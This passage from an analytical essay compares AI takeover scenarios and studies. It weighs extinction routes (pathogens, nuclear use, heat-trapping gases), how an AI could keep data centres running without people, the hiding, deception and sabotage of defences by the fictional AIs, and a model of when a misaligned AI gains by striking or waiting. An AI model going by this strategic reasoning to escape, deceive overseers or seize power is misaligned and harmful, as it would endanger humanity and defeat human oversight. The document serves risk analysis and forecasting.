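U3 offers vaccines and resistant crops to surviving governments that surrender. Russia accepts, and U3's soldiers put an explosive around Putin's neck. The United States and China refuse, fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities, and use their few remaining conventional missiles on U3's camps. U3 seems to be losing at first, but it disables satellites with malware, crashes drones into reconnaissance planes, and keeps its people and trucks moving, while the old armies run out of people who can repair their equipment.

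Clymer makes this too easy for U3. The war over Taiwan used up conventional missiles but not nuclear ones, and the roughly 1,700 strategic warheads that the United States has ready for use would be enough to hit dozens of camps and all their decoys. OpenEye's data centres, which hold most of U3's chips, are at known addresses in the United States. A government willing to destroy Russian cities would surely consider attacking them, but nobody in the story does.

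Consensus-1 faces no danger of retaliation because it controls the weapons that people might have used. Drones hunt down the people in bunkers and the sailors on submarines. If one person in 10,000 survived the pathogens, about 800,000 people would be left, and robots would outnumber them 40 to one even at the lowest estimate of 32 million robots built by mid-2030. U3 has few robots and far more survivors, so it sends soldiers in salvaged trucks to collect people and put them to work.

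Military integration therefore adds little to the initial attack, but it greatly improves the AI's chances afterwards, because an AI without it has to survive a war against whatever forces remain.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND in May 2025, examines whether an AI could kill all humans, not whether it would want to. It does not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it, looking at nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

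They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to kill everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

Vermeer's team was more worried about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, and did not rule it out.

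Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. Releasing less of them than the world's yearly output of plastic could make the whole planet uninhabitable, so people could not survive by moving towards the poles, as they could with ordinary global warming. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND report treats this as a real extinction threat but identifies no reason anyone would need AI to carry it out.

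The study also identifies four things an AI would need on any of these routes:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

Consensus-1 has all four. U3 has little control of physical systems, but it persuades laboratory workers to do what a robot would otherwise have to do. The study also allows for this, since for pathogens it requires either human help or robots that can do most kinds of work. An AI that deceives people well enough needs less integration, at least while those people are well enough to work.

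RAND also considers three ways in which AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons, which closely match how AIs come to use force in the stories. A government could deliberately put AI into the decision chain, as the generals in *AI 2027* do with other weapons. An AI could deceive the people who decide, either with false political messages or with false technical data, as U3 tries to do. Or it could gain unauthorised control over the systems, as Branwen hints. Weapons that can't kill everybody could still make another method more effective. According to a passage from the report quoted in The Sociable, a pathogen would not need to be as deadly if an AI also fired nuclear weapons at the places where people survived.

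In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, objects that RAND set the wrong threshold. It points out that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. Once an AI had control, the Observatory argues, it could take as long as it liked over any killing.

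The objection is right about takeover, which requires people to lose control but not to die. But the Dutch example is a weak guide to how many deaths it takes to make a government surrender, because the German army had already spent four days invading the country and was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. Britain lost more than 40,000 civilians in the Blitz and did not surrender. Governments also respond differently in Clymer's story, where Russia gives in when a fifth of the world's population is dead, while the United States and China keep fighting.

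### Whether the defences would improve too

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that the scenario's ending gives the leading AI almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet people in the scenario have cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he thinks the second strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and air filters into buildings.

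Buterin suggests, as an illustration, that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant tests by a factor of 3 and a stronger immune system by a factor of 1.5, or 18 in total. Someone with measles infects perhaps 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would lower that to between 0.7 and 1, so outbreaks would die out or barely continue. Buterin puts the combined reduction at 10 to 20 times, though, and at 10 measles would still spread, with each person infecting 1.2 to 1.8 others. If the tests failed to recognise a new pathogen, the reduction would be only 6-fold and each person would infect two or three others. The defence therefore depends heavily on its sensors, and Christiano's 2021 story is about an AI that corrupts sensors.

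Buterin argues that a good chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, though he doesn't claim that people would win such a war. Suppose the AI expects to keep a share *s* of everything it wants if it stays peaceful, to get all of it if an attack succeeds, and to lose everything if the attack fails. Attacking then benefits it on average only if the chance of success is greater than *s*. An AI that expects to keep 90 per cent of what it wants would need a better than 90 per cent chance of success. This should restrain Consensus-1 much more than U3, which controls very little and expects rival AIs to overtake it.

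The defences would work only under three conditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack all their defences at once. And it must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody bothers to prepare. Buterin is optimistic about defending against hacking because developers with good enough AI could find the bugs in their software before they release it. To help people resist persuasion, he wants them to have a local AI that is loyal to them, even if it is somewhat less clever than the persuader, and he thinks politicians and officials need it most.

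Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that in this ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He added that perhaps some academics work it out in 2028, but by then Agent-5 can sabotage them. Another commenter noted that all the new defences would come from AI, and that the best AIs are allied against humanity, so they could build bad defences. Yudkowsky doubted that people would prepare in time. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the first cases appeared.

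Tom Davidson of Forethought suggested that sabotage might expose the AI. OpenBrain's staff could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for 50 of their own. If the AI missed an excellent idea, the staff would have evidence against it and could retrain it. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could visibly fund many defensive projects and leave out only those that would stop it, and that people would never agree that the omission proved anything. He accepted that the situation would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI, but in the scenario the company's leaders trust it.

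They also disagreed about whether the second-strongest AI could defend against the strongest. Kokotajlo feared that a defender six months behind would lose, and said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another. Davidson thought six months would hardly matter, because physical equipment takes years to install anyway. But defensive equipment such as air filters also takes years to install, and an attacker with pathogens could strike before it is ready. In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind, a gap the team now considers closer to that in the real industry. Close rivals help only if at least one has an AI aligned with humanity. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, expected several misaligned AIs to cooperate and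 divide the gains, much as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*.

Buterin's argument is weakest against AI 2027, the scenario he was responding to, because by 2030 Consensus-1 would make the filters, write the software and advise the health ministries. The argument is stronger against an AI with a few secret laboratories in a world where other people have had good AI for several years. U3, the AI in Clymer's story, avoids that difficulty only because everything happens within months. Kokotajlo agreed that events would probably be less tidy than in AI 2027 and said he could imagine "a messy war" instead of a clean strike, though he still thought people would be in a grim position.

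### Military AI at the end of 2026

The United States is reorganising its forces around drones and robots. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the country's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), ranking alongside those that direct American forces in Europe or the Pacific. Its task is to advance autonomous and robotic capabilities across all the services (Trevithick 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*).

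Each service will also set up its own command under the new joint command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army had already ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command in a memo of 1 October (Scanlon 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). Under an internal Pentagon memo of 30 November, the joint command is meant to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

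That date falls in the month when the committee in *AI 2027* votes to keep using Agent-4, and a few months before Agent-5 enters the armed forces. But the new command is an organisation of people who will use autonomous machines, and nobody has proposed that an AI should command it. A drone that steers itself to a target after losing its radio link is autonomous in the military sense, but it would be useless to a misaligned AI that could not change its software or choose its targets. The command could matter more if it later became the single point of access to the drones' software and targeting. If every service connects its drones to shared software, an AI like Agent-5 would have to convince far fewer commanders, and one like Clippy would have to break into fewer systems.

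International rules are developing more slowly. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Even if the experts finish on time, the text will not be ready until late 2028, by which time the commanders in *AI 2027* have already given Agent-5 access.

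Governments have been more cautious about nuclear weapons. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision, but they set up no way to verify compliance. These commitments address the first of RAND's nuclear routes, in which a government deliberately gives AI a part in the decision. They give much less protection against deception, because a president who decides without AI still relies on radar data, intelligence reports and advisers. Clymer's warship also had a human in the loop, an officer who was deceived even though he checked the codes.

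## Keeping the machines running without willing humans

An AI that won a war would still depend on people. A pathogen that killed soldiers would also kill power station workers, and the AI would stop when the power failed. For this reason, RAND's list of what an AI would need to cause extinction includes the ability to keep running without human maintainers. The general term is self-sufficiency, the ability of AI systems to power, repair and replace their own hardware without willing human help.

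Ajeya Cotra proposed a stricter test in January 2026. She asks whether the AI systems, with their chips, factories and robots, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. An AI that forced prisoners to repair its generators would not need willing help, but it would fail Cotra's test.

Her test depends on what people have built as well as on AI's abilities. An AI might know how to operate every robot a power grid needs and still fail the test because nobody had made the robots. Cotra doubts this gap would last long. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as fast as they can, and thinks regulation and physical bottlenecks would delay them by no more than a couple of years.

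### What a data centre needs from people

The table gives rough estimates for an American data centre with ordinary stocks of fuel and parts.

| Need | Who meets it now | How long the AI could do without them |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | About 400,000 employees of electric utilities, plus fuel suppliers and equipment makers | A few days, on backup diesel |
| Cooling | Technicians on site, water companies, makers of pumps and chillers | Minutes if the pumps stop, perhaps months if only the maintenance stops |
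| Spare parts | Makers of power supplies, cables, network switches and much else | Months or years, depending on the stock |
| New chips | More than 80,000 people at the chipmaker TSMC, more than 40,000 at its supplier ASML, and thousands of other firms | Years, because chips wear out slowly |

Electricity is the most urgent need. More than 12,000 power plants feed the American grid. Gas provides about 40 per cent of the country's electricity, and gas plants store little fuel on site, so they need a constant supply from pipelines. Some pipeline equipment runs on electricity. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, gas shortages reduced power generation, and power cuts reduced the gas supply further. The state's grid came within about five minutes of a collapse that could have lasted for weeks, which its operators prevented by cutting off power to millions of customers.

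With nobody in the control rooms, a large grid would probably fail within days, and parts of it within hours. Many plants that could otherwise keep running would stop too, because nuclear reactors shut down when they lose their connection to the grid and most solar farms switch off when the lines around them go dead. Repairs can also be slow, since a large transformer can weigh hundreds of tons and a utility that orders one today may wait two years or more for it.

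Cooling matters almost as much, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. If the pumps or fans stop, a hall full of AI chips overheats within minutes and automatically shuts down to prevent damage. Even with the power on, filters clog, pumps wear out and coolant leaks.

New chips need the longest chain of suppliers. In *AI 2027*, TSMC in Taiwan still makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips in August 2027. TSMC's most advanced machines come from ASML, a Dutch company with about 5,000 suppliers, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts. Further back in the chain, someone has to mine unusually pure quartz, most of which comes from one small town in North Carolina.

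Chipmakers have not written down everything they know. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, discuss what would happen if everyone who works in chipmaking vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a particular problem on a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on exactly these tasks, because they can't make enough chips to meet demand and automation would help. She also expects AI to become good enough at learning to work out the rest from textbooks and experiments, though badly at first. An AI would benefit from the companies' training only if it waited until that training was finished. If it attacked earlier, it could still learn from textbooks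 and experiments, but it would have to keep its old chips running in the meantime.

### How fast the chips would wear out

Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models provides data for estimating how long AI chips would last without human maintenance. During 54 days of training the largest model on 16,384 H100 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions. It traced 148 of them to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' high-speed memory.

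If each of the 148 faults permanently destroyed a chip, the yearly failure rate *r* would be (148/16,384) × (365/54), or about 6.1 per cent. If that rate stayed constant and nobody replaced failed chips, the share still working after *t* years would be e^(−*rt*), and half would be left after (ln 2)/*r* years.

| Interruptions counted as dead chips | Yearly failure rate | Half are left after | A tenth are left after |
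|---|---|---|---|
| 148 (faulty chips) | 6.1% | 11 years | 38 years |
| 220 (chips and their memory) | 9.1% | 8 years | 25 years |
| All 419 | 17% | 4 years | 13 years |

Counting all 419 is much too pessimistic, since many were software bugs or network faults. Even some of the 148 chips may have needed only a restart or a small repair. But Meta's chips were fairly new, and old electronics usually fail more often, so the figure of 38 years is not very reliable.

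The estimate also assumes that one dead chip doesn't affect its neighbours. Meta's H100s sit in servers of eight. If a single fault disabled the whole server and nobody could open it, half the servers would be gone in about 17 months. In practice the other seven chips can usually do some work, but the difference between 17 months and 11 years gives an idea of how much it matters to have a technician who can open the servers.

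An AI could make its supply last even longer by leaving some chips switched off. If it ran 10,000 and kept another 10,000 in dry storage, it would use up about 610 spares a year, so the spares would last 16 years. Companies usually plan to replace AI chips after five or six years, largely because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, but an AI with no competitors left could keep using old ones.

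New chips are therefore the hardest of the four needs to meet and the least urgent. An AI needs them to grow, but it could keep running for a decade or more without them if it had power, cooling and somebody to swap parts. Power and cooling would fail much sooner. A blackout would also stop every machine in a region at once, including any electric robots that can't recharge, whereas chips fail one at a time, which gives an AI time to move its work elsewhere.

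### How the AIs in the stories solve the problem

In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 waits to release its bioweapon until "a sufficient number of robots have been built", according to the scenario's summary, and industrialisation then continues. Even the lowest of the earlier estimates gives it about 32 million robots by mid-2030, which could work as many hours as 130 million people. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AI running, so there would be enough robots to replace them if the robots were as versatile as people and in the right places. But the robots would also have far more AI to maintain than exists today.

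The robots depend on data centres. In the scenario's other ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that large AIs control the robots remotely and make them smarter than people. Without the internet, the robots fall back on smaller AIs in their own bodies, which can manage most simple jobs. If Consensus-1's robots work the same way, a big blackout would leave repairs to these smaller AIs, so Consensus-1 would need spare power stations and data centres in many places. It has two years of rapid construction in which to build them.

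The timing is less certain than the method. Cotra thinks AI might pass her test within five years, by early 2031, and more likely than not will pass it within ten. *AI 2027* has it happen by mid-2030, slightly before the earlier of her dates. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never happening.

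Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are limited more by their software than their hardware, so better AI would make existing designs much more useful. Lee thinks their hands are not good enough either, and he worries more about repairs. A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries by itself, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week has to keep going back to the factory. He also recalls writing that small delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, would soon be everywhere. Six years later they were not, even though the technology already worked when he wrote that.

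Lee's argument about repairs is a good one for the next few years, when a company can choose between a fragile robot and a reliable worker, but it is weaker in a world without people. Consensus-1 only needs enough robots to repair one another faster than they break, even if they cost more than human workers would. If a robot worked for a week on average and another robot needed a day to fix it, about one robot in eight would be under repair at any time and a similar number would be fixing them. That would be wasteful, but three-quarters would still be free for other work, provided there were enough spare parts, such as elbow motors.

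In Christiano's 2021 story, machines already build and maintain nearly everything, including one another, by the time people lose control. Christiano never says that machines can do every repair, but little seems to be left for people to do. This automation came from ordinary business, and nobody planned it as preparation for a takeover.

Christiano's 2019 account of a sudden breakdown is riskier for the AIs. People can't survive without the automated systems, but the systems may also depend on one another and on people. An automated company that stopped cooperating during a war could lose its electricity because the power company's AI had stopped too. AIs that wanted lasting influence would have a strong reason to keep the grid running through the crisis, so the cascade of failures might be less complete than Christiano imagines.

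Clymer's U3 attacks long before its robots can replace human workers, so it relies on stockpiles, human collaborators and salvage. By 2029 it is building nuclear power stations, but it needs human labour until about 2031. One reader objected that the surviving 3 per cent of humanity could not maintain all the industry U3 needs, which would soon stop working.

The objection is partly right. The survivors outnumber Cotra's tens of millions, but they are mostly starving, scattered and not working for U3. If the pathogens killed people regardless of their jobs, about 12,000 of the 400,000 American utility workers would be left, and about 2,400 of TSMC's staff. U3 would have to find them, and Taiwan has just been the centre of a war. But U3 no longer has to supply 8 billion people, so it doesn't have to maintain all the old industry, and 12,000 experienced workers could keep a few power stations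 going.

U3's choice to vaccinate criminal gangs and cult leaders is odd for the same reason. Power engineers and chip technicians would be more useful, though it might be harder to explain to them why they were being vaccinated against an unknown disease. U3 can coach untrained people through headsets, but some early mistakes with high-voltage equipment would be fatal.

Russia's surrender gives U3 a whole country with working power stations and the staff to run them, until American and Chinese missiles destroy much of it. Clymer never says who keeps OpenEye's American data centres running while the United States collapses. If nobody does, U3 will within days lose most of its ability to think, in the middle of the war. This is a bigger problem for the story's plausibility than the shortage of new chips.

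*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* does not show how Clippy keeps its machines running after humanity is dead. The headings "1 Year", "1 Decade" and "1 Century" follow the extinction, but they have no text under them. The story describes Clippy as practically immortal because some infected machine will always survive somewhere on the internet. That is true of an ordinary computer worm, because people keep its host machines powered. But Clippy's billion machines are mostly household devices on public grids, and nearly all of them would lose power within days of the nanomachines killing the grid operators.

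Clippy kills the air-conditioning repairman before the end of the month, so its headquarters, a supercomputer that sits in a pool of cooling liquid, would fare no better.

The nanomachines in Branwen's story could replace human workers if they can build things as well as destroy them, but the story only shows them killing people. Cotra treats something similar as a separate route to self-sufficiency. In her scenario, a superintelligence has people and robots do laboratory work that leads to tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. The AI might eventually run inside bacteria-like machines that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen, and it would then no longer need a power grid or a chip factory.

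### Whether dependence protects people

An AI that needs people has a reason not to kill them all. Cotra writes that if AIs wiped out everybody before becoming self-sufficient, they "would be taking themselves down with us". She thinks self-sufficiency is useful to forecast because it has to come before extinction, and because an AI planning a takeover would have to take steps towards it that people could watch for.

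Needing people to keep its machines running gives an AI a reason to delay an attack only if it has lasting aims and correctly understands what it depends on. An AI that cared only about this week's task would have no reason to avoid a blackout next month, though it would also have less reason to take over. An overconfident AI might attack too early and destroy both itself and humanity.

People might also try to use this dependence as leverage and cut off the power. This is easiest when a data centre runs on its own generators. Otherwise it shares a grid with hospitals and water pumps, and shutting down the whole grid would hurt people before it hurt an AI with a few days of diesel in reserve.

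An AI that has decided to attack might not need many human helpers. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how AIs could obtain one or more "AI headquarters", where they can run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. AIs could get human allies by deceiving or blackmailing them, or by honestly promising that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their friends better. The allies would rent the servers and buy the land, so the headquarters would officially be human property. AIs that already operated drones could defend territory openly, or make a deal with a government.

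Karnofsky answers the objection that people would simply unplug the machines, but he says little about breakdowns. The human allies in his scenario could also do the repairs. A large data centre often has only one or two hundred permanent staff, and a modern gas power station can manage with a few dozen. Including workers for the gas field and the pipeline, a few thousand people might keep one site running for as long as the spare parts lasted.

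Cotra suggests that a large AI population might one day need only thousands of people, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would need far more, because the last jobs that robots can't do are spread all over the world. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be at that mine. The same goes for logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling under floors to connect cables. Lee accepts that an AI could run a society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse.

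Both could be right, because an AI that wants to grow needs the mine in Chile, while one that only has to survive the next ten years can live off its stores. Cotra and Lee agree that the number of people needed matters and that nobody has worked it out. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole chain of production and track how many people could die without affecting the AIs. If the number of people the AIs needed fell to a few thousand, she argues, a small group of prisoners or willing defectors could make a takeover possible. Workers would not need much training if AIs coached them as Agent-5 coaches its builders. Luisa Rodriguez's summary of her interview with Kokotajlo presents such coaching, even of unskilled people, as a possible step on the way to robots.

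People forced to maintain a power station could wreck it, and an AI watching them through cameras would need other people or robots to stop them. U3 makes rebels disappear, which keeps order but loses a worker each time. Paid workers who didn't know whom they were working for would be more reliable, as long as there was still an economy where they could spend their pay.

### How small a surviving AI could be

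An AI that needs fewer chips also needs fewer people. Karnofsky assumes that an AI at about human level needs 10^14 calculations per second to run and 10^30 in total to train. The computation used to train it could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each. He argues that a huge population of AIs could fit into a fairly small space, perhaps underground.

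Three hundred million of Karnofsky's AIs could not run undetected in an underground room on present-day chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that an H100 performs 10^15 calculations per second, of which about 40 per cent is useful in practice, so one chip could run four of the AIs. Running all of them would take 75 million chips and, at 800 watts each, 60 gigawatts, about an eighth of average American electricity use. Karnofsky was writing about AI that arrives around 2036, on better hardware, but even chips ten times as efficient would need six gigawatts, and the heat they gave off would make the room easy to find.

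A small stock of chips looks much easier to keep running. U3's 10,000 H100s could run about 40,000 AIs of that kind on eight megawatts. Diesel generators would burn roughly 50,000 litres a day to produce that much power, or one and a half road tankers, and couldn't be supplied for long after the refineries close. Solar power would take about 80 hectares of panels, plus batteries for the night. The panels couldn't go under U3's canopies, but after a collapse there would be thousands of abandoned solar farms, and a team of electricians could disconnect one from the dead grid and set it up to run independently.

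Forty thousand tireless engineers with a solar farm, a warehouse of spare chips and a few thousand human helpers would have a reasonable chance of surviving for ten years. Whether they could rebuild a chip industry in that time is much less certain, for the reasons Lee gives. They would inherit many useful machines, but rust, floods and fires would destroy more of them every year. U3's survival until 2031 seems plausible, but its recovery by then seems far too quick.

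An AI can avoid nearly all these difficulties by leaving people alive and at work. Cotra considers it plausible that AIs could take control of the world and keep it while they still depended on people for important physical tasks. This happens in *AI 2027*, where Agent-5 still relies on human workers for every cable and pump when people lose control. That reliance doesn't help the workers, because they need the electricity too and have no reason to stop work.

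## Acting early or waiting: when ability and surprise replace integration

An AI that needs people to run its power stations has a good reason not to attack them until it no longer needs them. Yet Clippy attacks within days of its escape and U3 within months, while Agent-5 and its successor wait two and a half years after people have probably lost their last chance to stop them. All of these AIs want control and are willing to kill for it, so the difference in timing comes mostly from what each expects to happen if it waits.

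### Reasons to hurry and reasons to wait

In *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, Clippy spends its first night out as a single copy on somebody else's cloud server, not knowing whether anyone has noticed its escape. Lying low would be fatal if someone has, but if no one has, a quiet approach lasting years or decades would give it better odds than a quick takeover. Clippy is almost sure that it is safe, because it is still running, but "it's not 100.00% sure, and the rewards are enormous", so it hurries. In fact, the researcher is asleep and no alarm has gone off. The narrator calls the decision to hurry the biggest mistake Clippy ever makes, though one that any rational being in its place would make.

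Clippy also overlooks an option between acting early and waiting. It could copy itself to a few hundred badly protected servers, so that no single shutdown would destroy it, and then avoid attention. Instead, it uses its first copies for a theft that traders notice the next day.

U3, the AI in Clymer's story, is more careful. It waits at first, because OpenEye is paying to make it more intelligent and a whistleblower could end that. It spreads only once it has escaped surveillance. Its position then starts to worsen, because its software improvements run out once it reaches about 1,000 times the speed of a human expert, and other AIs are approaching the same plateau. From then on, the number of chips each AI controls will matter most. U3 secretly replaces some rival AIs with imitations that share its goals, but other data centres have defences too strong for it to risk an attack.

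U3 doesn't wait for generals and chief executives to give it more power, because officials decide slowly and the agreement between the United States and China keeps AI much more capable than Nova out of the ordinary economy. Instead, it chooses a weapon that will serve as "an equalizer". U3 would have preferred a less violent route, but it can't quickly acquire as much physical power as people have, so it plans to destroy most of theirs and then rebuild faster than anyone else.

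Agent-4 in *AI 2027* doesn't try to escape. OpenBrain will keep giving it more responsibility, including the design of its successor, as long as it looks aligned, and it would lose that by leaving. In December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, using the general disruption as a pretext, but that would be risky while people could still shut it down, so it prefers to work through the existing political system.

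Waiting also becomes safer for Agent-5, because people trust it more with every week that nothing terrible happens. Consensus-1 then waits "unusually long (by human standards)", since more power still improves its chances. In 2030 it spends about three months building factories around the places where people live, then attacks when it finds the people too much of an obstacle, though by then the attack doesn't affect who is in control.

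In Christiano's *What failure looks like*, AI systems that seek influence behave well as long as society could recover from a breakdown, because people would replace any that misbehaved. Once recovery is impossible, the systems gain more by securing influence in the world after the breakdown. A crisis such as a war brings that point sooner by putting society under strain.

In the main version of *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, the AIs seize the sensors to keep every report good. They have not been hiding other aims while waiting for the right moment. Christiano also considers a version in which the AIs behave well in training only to gain power for some other purpose. He expects people to lose control somewhat earlier in that version, because the AIs don't have to corrupt the sensors and only have to stop people from taking back the resources the AIs already control.

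In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano described a world in which the timing depends largely on people. He imagined 10 billion people alongside 100 billion AIs of about human ability, which by default would also run most of the armies that matter. Violence might break out if people tried to turn the AIs off, but he thought it more likely that people would not push back very hard. He compared them to somebody who is very rich on paper and keeps giving instructions, but never finds out why nothing happens. In that case, the AIs would never have to choose when to attack.

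### A simple model

Suppose an AI has a chance *p*₀ of winning if it strikes now and a higher chance *p*₁ if it first becomes more integrated. Let *s* be the chance that it lasts that long without anyone catching, replacing or overtaking it. If failure is worth nothing and victory is worth the same at either date, the AI should strike now if

*p*₀ > *s* × *p*₁

None of the stories gives these probabilities, so I use *p*₀ = 0.30 and *p*₁ = 0.95 as an illustration. The two choices are then equally good when *s* is 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32. If *s* is higher than that, the AI should wait, even if somebody will more likely than not stop it in the meantime.

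The wait from the end of December 2027 to mid-2030 is 30 months. If the monthly risk *m* is constant, *s* = (1 − *m*)³⁰, and an *s* of 0.32 corresponds to a monthly risk of about 3.8 per cent. The table keeps *p*₁ at 0.95 and varies only the AI's chance of winning now.

| Chance of winning now | Break-even chance of lasting 30 months | Break-even monthly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 7.2% |
| 30% | 32% | 3.8% |
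| 60% | 63% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 95% | 0.2% |

The more likely an AI is to win by acting now, the less risk it will accept by waiting. An AI that would almost certainly lose today can accept a great deal of risk while it waits. Ability and surprise can therefore replace integration, since both raise *p*₀, the chance of winning by acting now. But a single leaked memo can remove the surprise.

The model shows a flaw in Clippy's reasoning. Enormous rewards are no reason to hurry, because they make a later victory just as valuable as an early one. With the illustrative numbers, for haste to make sense, Clippy would need to believe there was about a 68 per cent chance that somebody had noticed its escape, and it doesn't. A better argument for haste is that Clippy could be discovered if it hid for decades. At a risk of 1 per cent a month, it would have a 55 per cent chance of lasting five years but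 only a 30 per cent chance of lasting ten, which is just below the break-even point.

A crisis can temporarily raise *p*₀. If *s* is 0.5, waiting gives the AI a 47.5 per cent chance of eventually winning, so it should not strike when its immediate chance is 30 per cent. If a war raised that chance to 60 per cent for a few weeks, it should strike then. Christiano's account of sudden breakdown is close to this, except that it involves many systems, and each would have to judge that the others were about to fail too. U3 creates its own crisis by starting a war.

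An AI can also reconsider every month. At a monthly risk *m*, waiting another month is worthwhile if it multiplies the chance of winning by more than 1/(1 − *m*). If *m* is 3.8 per cent, waiting is worthwhile for a rise from 30 to 32 per cent but not for one from 90 to 92 per cent. An AI in real danger should therefore strike while its chances are still improving. Consensus-1 is in almost no danger, so waiting is worthwhile even for tiny improvements.

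The assumption of constant risk doesn't fit Agent-5 well, because most of the risk to it comes in the first few weeks, while people could still shut it down. With the illustrative numbers, it could accept a 68 per cent chance of being caught during those weeks if the rest of the wait was safe.

The model leaves out partial success. An AI that failed to take over the world might still hold one country or keep hidden copies running, which would make an early attack less risky. The model also leaves out bargaining, in which an AI gives up its chance of total victory in return for a guaranteed share.

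Some AIs might also be content with what they have and see no reason to risk it. Agent-4, however, already directs most of OpenBrain's research and still thinks about how much more it could learn with the whole world's industrial and scientific resources. An AI that wanted only to finish its assigned research would have much less reason to take over.

### Less ability, but more pressure

In September 2021 the researchers Sammy Martin and Sam Clarke compared seven takeover scenarios, including the two processes Christiano described in 2019 and his 2021 story. They looked at how capable the AIs had to be, how much competitive pressure there had to be to keep deploying them, which decisions people had to get wrong, and how well short-term fixes worked.

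Takeover scenarios show a trade-off between ability and pressure. In the fast scenarios, a single AI starts with almost no resources but improves so quickly that nobody has time to respond. It needs extraordinary ability, especially at hacking and persuasion, because people control everything it wants to use. In the slow scenarios, AIs are already embedded in the economy and control factories, drones and money. They need less ability, and perhaps different skills, such as robotics. In Christiano's "whimper", AIs need no special ability because people gradually delegate all their power to them.

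The slow scenarios instead have to explain why people keep deploying dangerous systems for years, often after serious accidents. Martin and Clarke answer that competitive pressure must be strong enough to outweigh the warnings. The fast scenarios hardly need such pressure after the AI's release, because the takeover is complete before people could change their minds.

Martin and Clarke also thought it most dangerous if fixes worked for a while and then stopped working. If fixes never worked, a series of accidents would probably frighten people into stopping, while fixes that always worked would keep people in control. But a fix that works for now encourages people to hand over more. OpenAI responded to the escapes of 2026 in roughly this way, pausing briefly, isolating its models better and then carrying on. This shows that a frightening accident need not end development, though not that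 OpenAI's fixes will fail later.

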